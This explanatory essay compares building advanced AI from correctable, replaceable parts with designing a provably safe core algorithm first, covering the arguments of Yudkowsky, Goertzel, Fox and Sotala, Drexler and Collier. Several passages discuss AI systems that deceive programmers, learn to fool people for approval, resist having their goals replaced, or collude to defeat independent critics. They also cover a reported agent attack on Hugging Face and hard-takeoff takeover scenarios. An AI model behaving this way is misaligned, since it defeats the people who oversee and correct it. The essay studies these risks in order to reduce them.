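# Should advanced AI be built from correctable parts or from an algorithm designed in advance?

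## What are the two ways of building advanced AI?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. Older sources call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Researchers disagree about how to build it safely, and for about twenty-five years one of their disagreements has been about the order of the work. Supporters of the correctable-parts approach would assemble the system from separate components, preferably ones that people can inspect, then find its faults by testing or by use and repair them. Supporters of the design-first approach would work out the core algorithm, and why it is safe, before anyone builds a powerful system. The core algorithm is the set of procedures by which a system forms beliefs, chooses actions and changes itself.

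Car repair illustrates correction. A driver notices that the car pulls to the left under braking, and a mechanic traces the fault to one brake and replaces it, leaving the rest of the car alone. Bridge building illustrates prior design, because an engineer calculates the loads before construction instead of discovering the weak point once traffic is crossing. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), one of the earliest long treatments of the design-first approach, uses a bridge to explain engineering caution. A cautious investor in a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it in fifteen-ton trucks.

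Both examples mix the two approaches. Engineers calculated how the brakes would work before the first car left the factory, and inspectors keep replacing bolts in the bridge for as long as it stands.

### Two questions that the debate often merges

Ways of building advanced AI differ in whether the system consists of one piece or many, and in whether its builders rely for safety on correcting faults or on a design worked out beforehand. Either structure can go with either source of safety, although people often talk as though many parts went with correction and a single piece with prior design.

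A many-part system is built from modules. Each module has a defined job and a defined interface (what goes in and what comes out), and engineers can test or replace it without rebuilding the rest. A module's inner workings can be opaque. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes building advanced AI as many task-focused services, and he argues that people can control opaque algorithms by restricting what information and resources cross their boundaries.

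| | Safety comes mainly from correction | Safety comes mainly from prior design |
|---|---|---|
| **One piece** | A single trained network that developers test, retrain and test again | A single program whose core algorithm its designers proved safe before running it |
| **Many parts** | Components joined through interfaces, with developers replacing the faulty ones | Modules that each carry a formal specification, with a proof that together they meet a specification for the whole |

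Modules with formal specifications combine the two approaches. Suppose a delivery robot has a planning module and a braking module. The planner must never request a speed above 2 metres per second, and the brakes must be able to stop the robot within one metre from any speed up to that limit on a dry floor. If both modules meet their specifications, and the robot never exceeds the requested speed, it can always stop within one metre on a dry floor. The proof holds whatever method the planner uses, so engineers can replace the planner with any other that keeps to the speed limit. They get the convenience of replaceable parts and some of the assurance of an algorithm designed in advance, but only for the property they specified.

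Yudkowsky described a related arrangement in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the transcript of a discussion about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. If a subsystem's job is like proving theorems, he said, the designers need not care what produces the proofs, as long as it is not something hostile that can break out of its confinement. In the same discussion, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, described a sliding scale: the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in development they can add it. Building safety in from the start needs the least technical work, but he thought it would take much more outreach. On this view, correction and prior design differ by degree, and a project can fall anywhere between them.

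Neither camp relies wholly on one source of safety. In his 2001 design, Yudkowsky treats programmer error as nearly certain and includes an architecture for recovering from it. His standard for the first version is zero *nonrecoverable* errors, which is much weaker than zero errors. In the other camp, Ben Goertzel, who helped create the OpenCog project, wants a solid theory of how AGI systems think and behave. In a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he expects that theory to come from experiments with early systems. So the two camps differ mostly over what has to be known before anyone runs a capable system.

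### Algorithms, weights and specifications

In hand-written software a programmer sets down each instruction, and a patient reader can follow what the program will do. Neural networks, the basis of nearly all current AI, work differently. A network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Nobody chooses these numbers by hand. Training starts from arbitrary weights and repeats one step a great many times: run the network on examples, measure the error, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. In its simplest form the rule for a weight *w* is

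*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error grows as *w* grows, and *η* is a small number that sets the length of the step.

The whole procedure for training and running a language model can be very short. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a 200-line Python file that trains and runs a small GPT, the type of language model behind ChatGPT. He writes in *microgpt* that the file contains the full algorithmic content of such a model and that "Everything else is just efficiency." *Demystifying AI*, Julio's introduction to the file for programmers, compares the model's 4,192 parameters with the hundreds of billions in production models.

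A reader could understand those 200 lines fully and still have little idea how a large model of the same type will answer a given request, because the answer depends on the weights, which no one wrote. "Algorithm" can therefore mean two things. A laboratory has its *training* algorithm written down in full, but it has no written account of the *core* algorithm, which is whatever procedure the trained weights carry out when the model forms a belief or picks an action. The design-first camp wants to understand the core algorithm beforehand.

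A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, it requires that no number in the output be smaller than the one before it, and that the output contain exactly the numbers in the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program or model meets its specification under stated assumptions. For the sorting program, one assumption is that the processor works as its manual describes.

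The meaning of "provably safe" for an advanced AI is less settled. In the IEET essay, Goertzel suggested that mathematical arguments, together with assumptions that some responsible party believed reasonable, would have to imply that the system is safe. He left open whether that party would be the overwhelming majority of scientists or the institute asking for the proof.

Self-modification is one of two further terms for what the camps most often disagree about. It means that a system changes its own code, parameters or goals, or builds its successor. In the Open Philanthropy transcript, Yudkowsky distinguished it from ordinary learning, saying that self-modification changes code, whereas learning adds knowledge within a fixed set of algorithms. This distinction is less clear for neural networks, because training stores what a network learns as changes to its weights. A developer retraining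 a model does not count as self-modification, because the system itself must make the change.

Distribution shift is a change between the conditions in which developers tested a system and those in which it acts. The delivery robot faces one when somebody mops the floor. Yudkowsky calls it "context change" and gives the example of a policy that succeeds 10,000 times in simulation and then runs once in the real world. The real trial comes from a different distribution, so the 10,000 successes are weaker evidence about it than they would be about another simulated trial.

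If the robot then slides too far, it has failed at the task its developers gave it. Misalignment is a different fault, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, perhaps very competently.

### How developers build current systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, divides building an AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the training data. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model by training it on narrower data and by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. They then combine the model with other software, release the result, and keep monitoring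 and updating it. In practice, the stages overlap. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The fourth stage, integration, turns a *model* into a *system*. In Bengio and colleagues' example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that connects several models to a chat interface, content processing, web access and other applications. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs, and "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan ahead, pursue goals and use tools.

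A current system has a written training procedure, a largely opaque learned network, and ordinary software and tools around that network. The outer software is fully modular, so an engineer can replace a filter without changing the network. No one designed the network's internal parts or assigned them jobs before training. The features it relies on, from edges in an image to whole faces, emerge as training adjusts the weights.

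No one specified the network's behaviour in advance either, the way one can specify a sorting program's. Bengio and colleagues write that developers alternate post-training with tests until the results show that the model meets "desired specifications". But passing tests is evidence about the tested cases, while a formal specification with a proof would cover every case within its assumptions.

Developers now rely more on correction than on advance design to make AI safe. They gather reports from users, measure performance, and address the problems they find, often by training the model further or giving it access to a database of recent facts. This is only partly like repairing a car in a garage. A mechanic replaces the bad brake with a good one, whereas further training adjusts the model's weights until its outputs improve, and can do so without anyone locating the fault.

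Who can make or undo such corrections depends on who holds the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if its code and training data are not public. Outsiders can use a closed-weight model only through an interface that the developer controls. A release licence sets the legal terms for copying, changing and using code or weights. Operational security is the set of practices that protect a project's ideas, code and weights from theft, leaks and tampering.

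### A short history of the dispute

Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* on 15 June 2001 through the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed MIRI. In 2008 David Hart and Ben Goertzel contributed a paper to a workshop at AGI-08, a conference on artificial general intelligence. Their paper was about OpenCog, an open-source framework for combining different AI methods. Bill Hibbard's "Open Source AI" appeared on the same programme.

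The camps had not yet separated when the Singularity Institute and Goertzel's company Novamente provided OpenCog's first funding. Goertzel also held the title of Director of Research at the institute. That relationship faded after the institute's leadership changed, and in 2010 he published his disagreement with the institute in the IEET essay. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, both of MIRI, debated strategy with Steinhardt, Dario Amodei (now head of the AI company Anthropic), and the charity analyst Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy's transcript comes from that meeting.

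Drexler published his model of AI services in January 2019, at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. A month later OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, a trained language model, and over the next few years the successors of such models overtook both programmes. OpenCog's developers no longer maintain the original framework's repository and describe its contents as "very far from" AGI. The transformer, a neural-network design, came from neither programme, but Bengio and colleagues note that most leading general-purpose models now use it.

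## Why might the core algorithm have to be designed first?

Much of the case for designing the core algorithm first comes from Yudkowsky's arguments in two 2013 exchanges. One was a strategy discussion that Open Philanthropy published, and the other was under Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala's essay about the Singularity Institute (SI), *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, where he left a long comment. He argued that small errors in self-modification accumulate, and that experience will correct an AI's false beliefs but not its wrong goals. He also argued that engineers can fit opaque parts into a safe architecture, but can't add that architecture to an opaque system that is already built.

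### Small errors over a billion changes

A self-modifying AI judges each change to itself by the goals it has at the time. If one change alters those goals, the AI will judge every later change by the altered goals. Unlike a mechanic who notices a bad brake and replaces it, the AI may then find nothing to correct. Yudkowsky therefore called each self-modification a potentially critical failure.

He wrote in his comment that over a billion modifications, "any conditionally independent probability will sum to ~1". He meant that if each change has its own chance of failure, however well the earlier changes went, at least one failure is almost certain.

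Let *p* be the chance that a single change corrupts the goals. The goals survive one change with probability 1 − *p*, two changes with probability (1 − *p*)², and *n* changes with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

The approximation holds when *p* is small, and *np* is the expected number of corrupting changes. With a billion changes and a one-in-a-billion chance of corruption at each, *np* is 1 and the goals survive with a probability of about 37%. (Yudkowsky's "sum to ~1" is a little loose, because the billion chances add up to 1 but the chance of at least one corruption is 63%.) If the chance at each change is one in a million, *np* is 1,000 and the probability of survival is about 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵.

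A repair step greatly improves the odds. Suppose that after every change a checker catches and fully reverses 99.9% of corruptions. The chance that a change leaves lasting corruption falls from one in a million to one in a billion, and the chance of surviving a billion changes rises from practically zero to 37%. A checker that caught 99.999% would raise it to 99%. But the checker has to work as well on the billionth change as on the first, and a self-modifying system may be able to change the checker too.

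The goals are also more likely to survive if each change is safer than the one before. If the first change has a 1% chance of corrupting them, and that chance shrinks by a tenth with each later change (to 0.9%, then 0.81%), the chances add up to no more than 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however many changes follow. The goals then survive with a probability of about 90%, even though the first change is ten thousand times as risky as a one-in-a-million change.

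| Chance that one change corrupts the goals | Number of changes | Chance that the goals survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 1 billion | practically 0 |
| 1 in a million, with a repair step that catches 99.9% of faults | 1 billion | 37% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1 billion | 99% |
| 1 in 100 at first, then a tenth smaller with each change | any number | about 90% or more |

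So near-certain failure follows only if the risk per change stays roughly constant or falls too slowly to keep the total small. Yudkowsky gave no measurement of that risk, and his figure of a billion is an illustration. Ordinary engineering gives some reason to expect the risk to fall, since people learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky doubts this because a system on its way to superintelligence keeps entering conditions that nobody could test earlier, so later changes might be more dangerous than early ones.

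Whether an AI's goals survive also depends on whether each change to itself carries an independent risk. Suppose that one design decision settles whether all later changes are safe, and that the designers have a 90% chance of getting it right. The goals then have a 90% chance of surviving whether the AI changes itself once or a billion times, because later changes add no further risk. Yudkowsky wanted a design like this, though he denied that he was seeking perfect safety. Because a computer chip is highly deterministic, he thought it might be possible to prove something about self-modification that would hold for every change. The AI would still reason about the outside world in probabilities, but the part that approved changes to itself would work more like theorem-proving.

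### False beliefs and wrong goals

Yudkowsky thinks a very capable AI would find the faults in its beliefs but not those in its goals. As he put it in the Open Philanthropy discussion, "reality bites back" when a belief is false.

Suppose an AI believes, at odds of 99 to 1, that objects fall upward. It lets go of a cup, which falls to the floor. That result is a thousand times less likely under the AI's theory than under the ordinary one, so by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the AI divides its odds by a thousand, leaving them at about 1 to 10. A second cup lowers them to about 1 to 10,000. Yudkowsky thinks an AI too damaged to make this correction would end up as scrap before it could endanger anyone.

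An AI can't discover that its goal is wrong by observing the world, as it could with a mistaken prediction about a falling cup. Suppose an AI has a utility function, a rule that assigns each possible outcome a number, and a faulty change alters 10% of it. The remaining 90% gives the AI no sign of the error. If the altered rule favours paperclips, the AI will count more paperclips as success.

Steinhardt asked why goals had to be so different from beliefs. He suggested that designers could give an AI a rule for *learning* what to value, which the two men called a meta-utility function, so that evidence could correct its goals too. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, but said that someone would have to build the rule in explicitly. He estimated that getting the rule right was 10% of the problem, and that making the rest of the AI keep following it as it improved itself was the other 90%.

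Steinhardt also expected ordinary commercial pressure to produce some of this technology. He described a program that learned from an expert's driving how strongly to prefer smooth ground to bumpy or slippery ground. Yudkowsky asked whether the program was given the types of road already labelled, and it was. He would have been impressed if it had formed the idea of slipperiness by itself.

An idea such as "what people really want" is a harder case. Yudkowsky said that an AI that has to predict people will learn what makes them approve of things, including every way of fooling them, because deception also produces approval. Steinhardt replied that a good model of people would separate the reasons they approve, and that their actual desires would be one concept among perhaps a thousand. But nothing would connect that concept to the AI's actions. By this point they agreed that facts about the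 world cannot by themselves give a system the right values, and that somebody has to supply the connection.

Human feedback is the obvious way to give an AI the right goal, and it works as long as people can tell which goal the system has. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that aims to produce smiles but at first can do so only by making people happy. Its developers watch it produce happiness 10,000 times. Later it becomes able to make smiling faces directly, covers everything with them, and stops making anyone happy. He said the AI was never confused about its goal and that its programmers had misunderstood what it was doing. He added that if safe AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because an AI's inner workings were easier to make transparent than he thought. Amodei called this the "linchpin" of the debate.

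### Where opaque parts are acceptable

Yudkowsky did not demand a proof for every component. He said that once designers have outlined a safe system, they will find many places where they can use whatever method works, because the surrounding design limits what can go wrong. He was "much gloomier" about the reverse order, in which someone first builds a powerful system by whatever methods work and then tries to add the safe architecture. Engineers might reuse pieces of such a system in a safe one, but he doubted that they could make the whole system safe. In his comment under the Sotala essay, he compared making it safe to making Google Maps play chess with its route-search algorithm.

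Engineers don't need to understand the delivery robot's planner to limit the robot's speed, because they enforce the limit at the planner's interface. Suppose instead that a single network turns camera images directly into wheel movements. Engineers can still add some safety afterwards by fitting a limiter to the motor, but they cannot limit the robot's goals unless they can find where in the network those goals are. The argument about retrofitting is therefore strongest for properties that no one can check at the system's interface.

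Muehlhauser thought the market would tend to produce the wrong kind of system. He guessed that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". People who write autopilot software need guarantees about how it will behave, so they choose a different architecture from people who only want a problem solved cheaply.

To test the limits of the demand, Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would build a safe AI using a hypothetical vision module sold by Google. The module would be learned and good enough to fly a plane, but its workings would be statistical and hard to interpret. Yudkowsky said he was "basically happy" to use it, provided that the learning algorithm was well understood and that the module formed beliefs and made no decisions about policy. He also accepted learned policies, with some nervousness, as long as the system did not use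 them to decide how to modify itself. He was much more worried by a motor-control algorithm that steered the AI's own thinking, and by a "boiling soup" of programs that mutated and competed. His approval was limited to the computing power of the day, and he would have been far more worried by the same algorithms running on a computer the size of the moon.

MIRI later stated the design-first case in similarly moderate terms. In an essay on its approach, it called extensive testing "essential, but not sufficient" for smarter-than-human systems, and asked that developers also understand how a system searches for solutions before they run it. Its example was a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell. They used a genetic algorithm, which varies candidate designs and keeps the best, to produce a circuit that oscillates. One successful design did not use the capacitors that a human engineer would have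 used. Instead, it used tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation that left out radio waves would not have revealed this. The case supports MIRI's warning about unexpected solutions, but it also supports testing on real hardware, which is how the experimenters discovered this one.

MIRI did not expect anyone to run the ideal algorithm its theory might describe. It compared the theory to Claude Shannon's 1950 explanation of how a computer with unlimited power could play perfect chess. Deep Blue used shortcuts throughout when it beat the world champion 46 years later, but MIRI argued that programmers without Shannon's concepts would not have been ready to start on those shortcuts.

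### Goertzel's case for learning from early systems

Goertzel had already rejected the institute's position, which he called the "Scary Idea", in his 2010 essay for IEET. The position was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably bring the human race to an involuntary end. He could find no clear written argument for this, so he pieced one together from its supporters' statements.

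The argument had four premises. First, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people. Second, human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them. Third, an AI above a certain level is fairly likely to go through a "hard takeoff", in which it improves itself so fast that people have little hope of stopping it. Fourth, a hard takeoff from a design without a proof of friendliness will very probably produce a system with no respect for people's right to exist.

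Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but accepted none of the others. He argued that human values are probably robust because they have changed throughout history and take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before some AI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very bright person, and he expected progress towards that level to be gradual. He said he had no strong sense of the odds of different outcomes after such a takeoff.

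He also doubted that anyone could produce the proof. Mathematical proofs about computers assume ideal machines, but real ones obey physical laws that scientists may yet revise. A proof that a system will always pursue some goal *G* is no use until somebody has defined "safety" precisely enough to serve as *G*. He suspected that any system with high general intelligence and realistic computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He thought his own design, GOLEM, might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computation to build.

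He wanted researchers to learn from early systems such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot butlers by studying their ethics along with their intelligence. Once researchers had a theory, humanity could decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. He feared malicious people with early AGI more than a hard takeoff, and he saw the diseases that AGI might cure as a reason against waiting.

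Goertzel expects the risk in the calculation above to fall as developers learn, and expects them to learn enough before any system starts improving itself out of their control. He also doubts that anyone can prove an AGI safe, but even if he is right, an unproved one may still be unsafe to build. Someone who accepts the Scary Idea could agree with him about proof and conclude that nobody should build AGI at all.

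The economist Robin Hanson, replying in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, also doubted that an unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. Even if one could, he thought its makers were very unlikely to constrain it with a provably friendly design, and even less likely to if they were a small, secretive team.

### Imperfect safety that arrives in time

Fox and Sotala accepted more of the institute's worries but questioned its timing. They argued that a team using rough methods will probably finish an AGI before one that insists on a proof, so the proof may come too late to matter. The proof may also contain a mistake, and engineers will have to compromise when they turn the theory into a working program. A provably safe design would therefore need many of the same practical safeguards as any other.

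They illustrated the choice with numbers. Suppose the institute has a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. Fox and Sotala would prefer a strategy that offers only a 40% promise of safety and has a 40% chance of success. If the 40% promise is a probability that the system turns out safe, the comparison is

0.10 × 1.00 = 10% against 0.40 × 0.40 = 16%

and the imperfect strategy wins. It keeps its lead as long as the safeguards, once in place, work more than 25% of the time.

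Yudkowsky answered that they would not work nearly that often. He wrote that people who settle for a 40% chance never examine the problem closely enough to discover that their probability of doom is close to 1 instead of 60%. He reasoned that errors would accumulate over a billion modifications. If he is right, the 16% falls to nearly nothing and the 10% is better. The two sides disagree about whether the system takes its 60% risk once or a new risk with every change, and neither had data on that. Fox and Sotala conceded that a purely theoretical programme could be the right choice if a hard takeoff were certain to follow soon after the first AGI, but they did not think anybody knew that it would.

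One commenter proposed several layers of security, each fallible, in case a proof was wrong. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand, if their failures were independent. Another commenter expected a superhuman AI to find a single hole that ran through all the layers.

Yudkowsky saw some use for fallback checks, including a tripwire that would stop an AI as soon as it formed the goal of deceiving its programmers. But he thought developers should respond to such an alarm by abandoning the whole approach. He wrote that developers who corrected the problem and announced that the AI was back on track were committing a kind of suicide that they imagined had an 80% chance of working. He took the alarm as evidence that the designers misunderstood the system, whereas an engineer who favors correctable parts would take it as evidence that one part was faulty.

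### Would a dangerous system break first?

In the Open Philanthropy discussion, Steinhardt and Amodei gave another reason for optimism. Steinhardt called the AI that mistakes smiles for happiness "extraordinarily dysfunctional". He said the world changes all the time, so a system that goes badly wrong whenever something changes will not reach even human intelligence. Amodei suggested that a large share of potentially world-ending AIs might make some crippling mistake first, and so never threaten anyone.

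Yudkowsky agreed that this had been happening for sixty years, but said that AIs in that time had understood the world too poorly to destroy it. He thought this protection would end as AIs improved. He said that working was necessary for an AI to be safe, but not sufficient.

Steinhardt's argument is convincing about false beliefs but less so about wrong goals. An AI with a poor model of the world will fail at most of what it attempts, and its developers will notice. An AI that understands the world very well but pursues the wrong goal may pass every test of competence, so developers can correct the goal only if early failures are visible enough to learn from. Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected AI disasters to grow gradually, so that people could chart them and react, but he did not expect that kind of warning.

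### The 2025 version of the argument

In 2013 Yudkowsky still meant to build a safe AI, but by 2025 he wanted the world to stop developing superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die (quoted in Lawfare's review). The book still belongs to the design-first camp because its warning is limited to techniques and understanding like today's.

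The book's new emphasis is that developers *grow* modern AI instead of crafting it. Training sets the weights, so developers cannot type in the goals they want the system to have. In *Resources for Chapter 2*, the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs are code running on computers but don't fit many of the assumptions people make about human inventions.

This adds something that the earlier calculation left out. The quantity (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that an AI *keeps* its goals, and keeping them is no help if they were wrong at the start. If *q* is the chance that the first version has the right goals, the chance that they are right and stay right is

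*q* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *q* at 50%, even flawless self-modification leaves a chance of only 50%. The claim that AI is grown is a claim about *q*.

Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book in *Asterisk* magazine, argues that this claim cannot support the book's conclusion. Collier points out that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would craft AI by hand. His reason then was that an AI's values would shift suddenly and drastically while it improved itself. If that is true, the second factor is close to zero and it hardly matters how anyone built the first version. This is a good argument against treating "grown, not crafted" as the foundation of the case, but a reader who doubts that values would shift during self-improvement can still reasonably worry about a low *q*.

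Collier thinks growing an AI may even help, because developers train the leading models on human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, "Sydney", tried to break up a journalist's marriage, it behaved more like a jealous ex-girlfriend than an alien, and developers have since made such open hostility very rare. But she agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody should expect the same techniques to work on much more capable and autonomous systems.

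Her main objection is to their claim that humanity gets only one try. If AI advances continuously, even quickly, developers can learn from each system before they build the next, so they get more than one try. The book hardly argues for the sudden jump that would prevent this. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff, but she disagrees. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, also fault the book for offering too little evidence.

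Defenders of the book reply that it treats present research as insufficient, not irrelevant. That position is easier to defend and is close to MIRI's earlier view of testing, but it makes it harder to justify being nearly certain of disaster. Doing so requires showing that the lessons from each generation of AI will be insufficient for the next, even when developers have time to apply them.

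## Why might separate, replaceable parts be safer?

Developers can more easily use what they learn from one AI system to improve the next if a fault in one part leaves the other parts intact. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made the classic case for building complex things this way in "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962). He told a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora.

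### Two watchmakers

Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, each make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning both shops. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly, so an unfinished watch falls apart when he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of those into a watch. When his phone rings, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

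Suppose the phone has a 1% chance of ringing each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, and his chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. Hora needs only ten steps without a call to finish an assembly, and his chance is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. He has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but a call never makes him redo more than ten steps.

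Counting the steps that calls waste, the average number of steps needed to complete an assembly of *n* parts is

(1 / 0.99ⁿ − 1) / 0.01

Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch. Hora needs 10.6 steps per assembly and about 1,170 per watch. At ten seconds a step, Hora finishes a watch in a little over three hours, while Tempus needs about 268 days without sleep. That makes Hora about 2,000 times as fast. (Simon's own rougher estimate was about 4,000.)

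Hora is faster because his faults stay local, so each one is quick to repair. But the story does not show that his watches keep good time. Both men notice the damage from an interruption at once because the piece they are assembling falls apart. A gear with one tooth too few would stay in place through every stage of assembly, so Hora would not notice the fault and would still finish the watch sooner.

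Simon thought many complex systems were "nearly decomposable", meaning that the interactions inside each part are much stronger than those between parts. He imagined a building whose rooms have thick walls, with thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Temperatures even out quickly between the cubicles of one room and slowly between rooms. Someone can predict a room's temperature over the next few minutes while ignoring the rest of the building. Over a whole day the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures. For the same reason, an engineer can repair one module by itself if it affects the other modules only weakly or slowly.

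### AI services with limited tasks

Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model applies this way of building to advanced AI. The model describes a collection of task-focused services, some of which develop new ones. Together, the services could eventually do anything an AGI could, although no single one would need to do it all.

Each service has a limited purpose, scope of action and budget, and its developers decide which side effects are acceptable. Driving software drives particular cars, usually on particular streets. A system for studying cancer would run experiments in particular laboratories. These limits apply to the task and its resources, and a service may still need very broad knowledge. A good translation system might draw on history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends when it has translated the text.

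Drexler's example of a more ambitious service is engineering design, which he divides into steps:

1. A client describes what they want to a conversational interface, in words and sketches.
2. Another component turns the description into a technical specification and refines it with the client.
3. A design component generates candidates, simulates them and scores them against the specification.
4. People, with AI tools to help them, screen the results and compare competing designs before anyone builds one.
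5. Developers use experience with the finished product to improve the next version of the service.

None of these components is tasked with improving itself or bringing about some state of the whole world. Drexler argues that training will tend to keep them on their tasks, since anything else they do uses computing power and makes them less efficient. This argument is persuasive for wasteful behaviour, but weaker for unwanted behaviour that uses little computing power or raises the score developers use to measure success. Drexler himself says that competition for customers could favour AI systems whose advice is appealing but harmful.

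Separating the development of a service from its use answers part of Yudkowsky's argument about a billion self-modifications. A design service does not rewrite itself while it designs a bridge. Its developers test each new version before releasing it, which gives people a chance to find faults. But Drexler also expects AI to automate AI research. He thinks basic research could go ahead quickly and safely with little human guidance, while people concentrate on applications. A corrupted research tool might then affect many services before anyone examined it.

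Separate components also make some tests easier to interpret. For example, when developers test a standalone model that predicts which actions people will approve of, a wrong answer is probably a mistake. If the same ability is part of an agent with its own goals, developers also have to consider whether the agent is deceiving them.

Repair becomes more valuable when many copies of a system share their experience. Suppose that developers promptly correct the cause of each new error in every copy once the error first appears. With *N* copies in use, any particular copy then has at most a 1/*N* chance of meeting a given error. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, each owner has at most a 1-in-100,000 chance of being the first to discover that the software misreads a certain kind of junction. This is a strong argument for correction when the world can survive the first failure. Correction after the first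 failure doesn't protect against an error that lets a system escape its developers' control, because they may be unable to repair the system after that.

Drexler writes that his model's safety features "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling AGI. Someone could use the services it describes to build a dangerous agent, and he sees no clear line between a safe collection of services and an unsafe agent. He also warns that connected services might begin to act like an agent without anyone intending it, and he asks for more research on how to prevent this.

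### Separate roles for planning and acting

In 2023 Drexler adapted these ideas to large language models and other generative models, which produce text, images or plans. His open agency model divides a large project, such as building a factory, into separate roles.

People begin by stating a goal, a budget and any other constraints. Several generative models propose plans, most of which nobody will use, and other models criticise and compare them. People choose a plan with the help of these assessments. Agents with narrow tasks then carry it out in small steps, each with its own schedule and budget, while independent systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

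In an open agency, the proposer has to write out its plan because other components must judge and execute it, whereas a single agent's plan can remain inside the network as a pattern of numbers that nobody knows how to read. Drexler suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations. Goals are also easier to change in an open agency, because a planning model receives its goal in a prompt, which people can rewrite, while an agent with a fixed goal may resist having it replaced.

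The division is by role, and Drexler stresses that large models of any capability could fill any or all of the roles. A company's audit is useful even if the auditor and the accountant had the same training, because the auditor has a different job and does not report to the accountant. The open agency model therefore requires judges who are independent of the planners, but it does not require weak components.

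### Collusion between AI systems

Separating the planner from the judges achieves nothing if the judges cooperate with a dishonest planner. Drexler argues that such collusion would be fragile and that developers could prevent it. He says collusion is easiest among a few similar participants who deal with one another repeatedly, can see what the others do, and know that they are all in the same position. It is also easier if it can succeed without everyone joining.

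He would reverse each of these conditions. Developers would use many systems with different training, different information and opposing objectives. Each would handle a problem without remembering earlier ones, so it could not build relationships with the others or reward them for past favours. Any critic could expose a bad plan, so the scheme would fail unless every critic joined it. Developers would also have reasons besides safety to work this way, because competing proposals and varied criticism improve the answers.

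How much this helps depends on how independent the critics are. Suppose that each of ten critics has a 50% chance of staying silent about a dangerous plan. If their choices are independent, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Now add a 10% chance that the critics share a flaw from their training that silences all of them. The chance of silence rises to

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.001 ≈ 10.1%

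Ninety more critics would still leave it at 10%. Critics can share a flaw without conspiring, since ten who all fail to understand a plan will approve it as readily as ten who are hiding something. Having many agents doesn't guarantee that they won't actively cooperate, either. According to the evaluation organisation METR, hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

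A more theoretical objection is that superintelligent systems might coordinate without communicating. Each could work out that others like it exist, reason in the same way, and arrive at the same plan to deceive people. Drexler replies that systems capable of this would also work out that some of the others were *unlike* them, including judges and competitors with reasons to expose them, and would see that deception was risky. This is reasonable if developers have created that variety. But he supports his reply with an analysis of incentives, which developers cannot use to predict how different two models trained on much the same text will be.

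### OpenCog and gradual development

OpenCog, which combines several AI methods, shows how much the parts of a system may depend on one another. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) describe several components that share a store called the AtomSpace, a network of concepts and the weighted links between them. One component reasons over the store with probabilistic logic, and another learns procedures by building small programs. An attention system directs processing towards the knowledge that seems most important at the time, and a goal system holds written goals.

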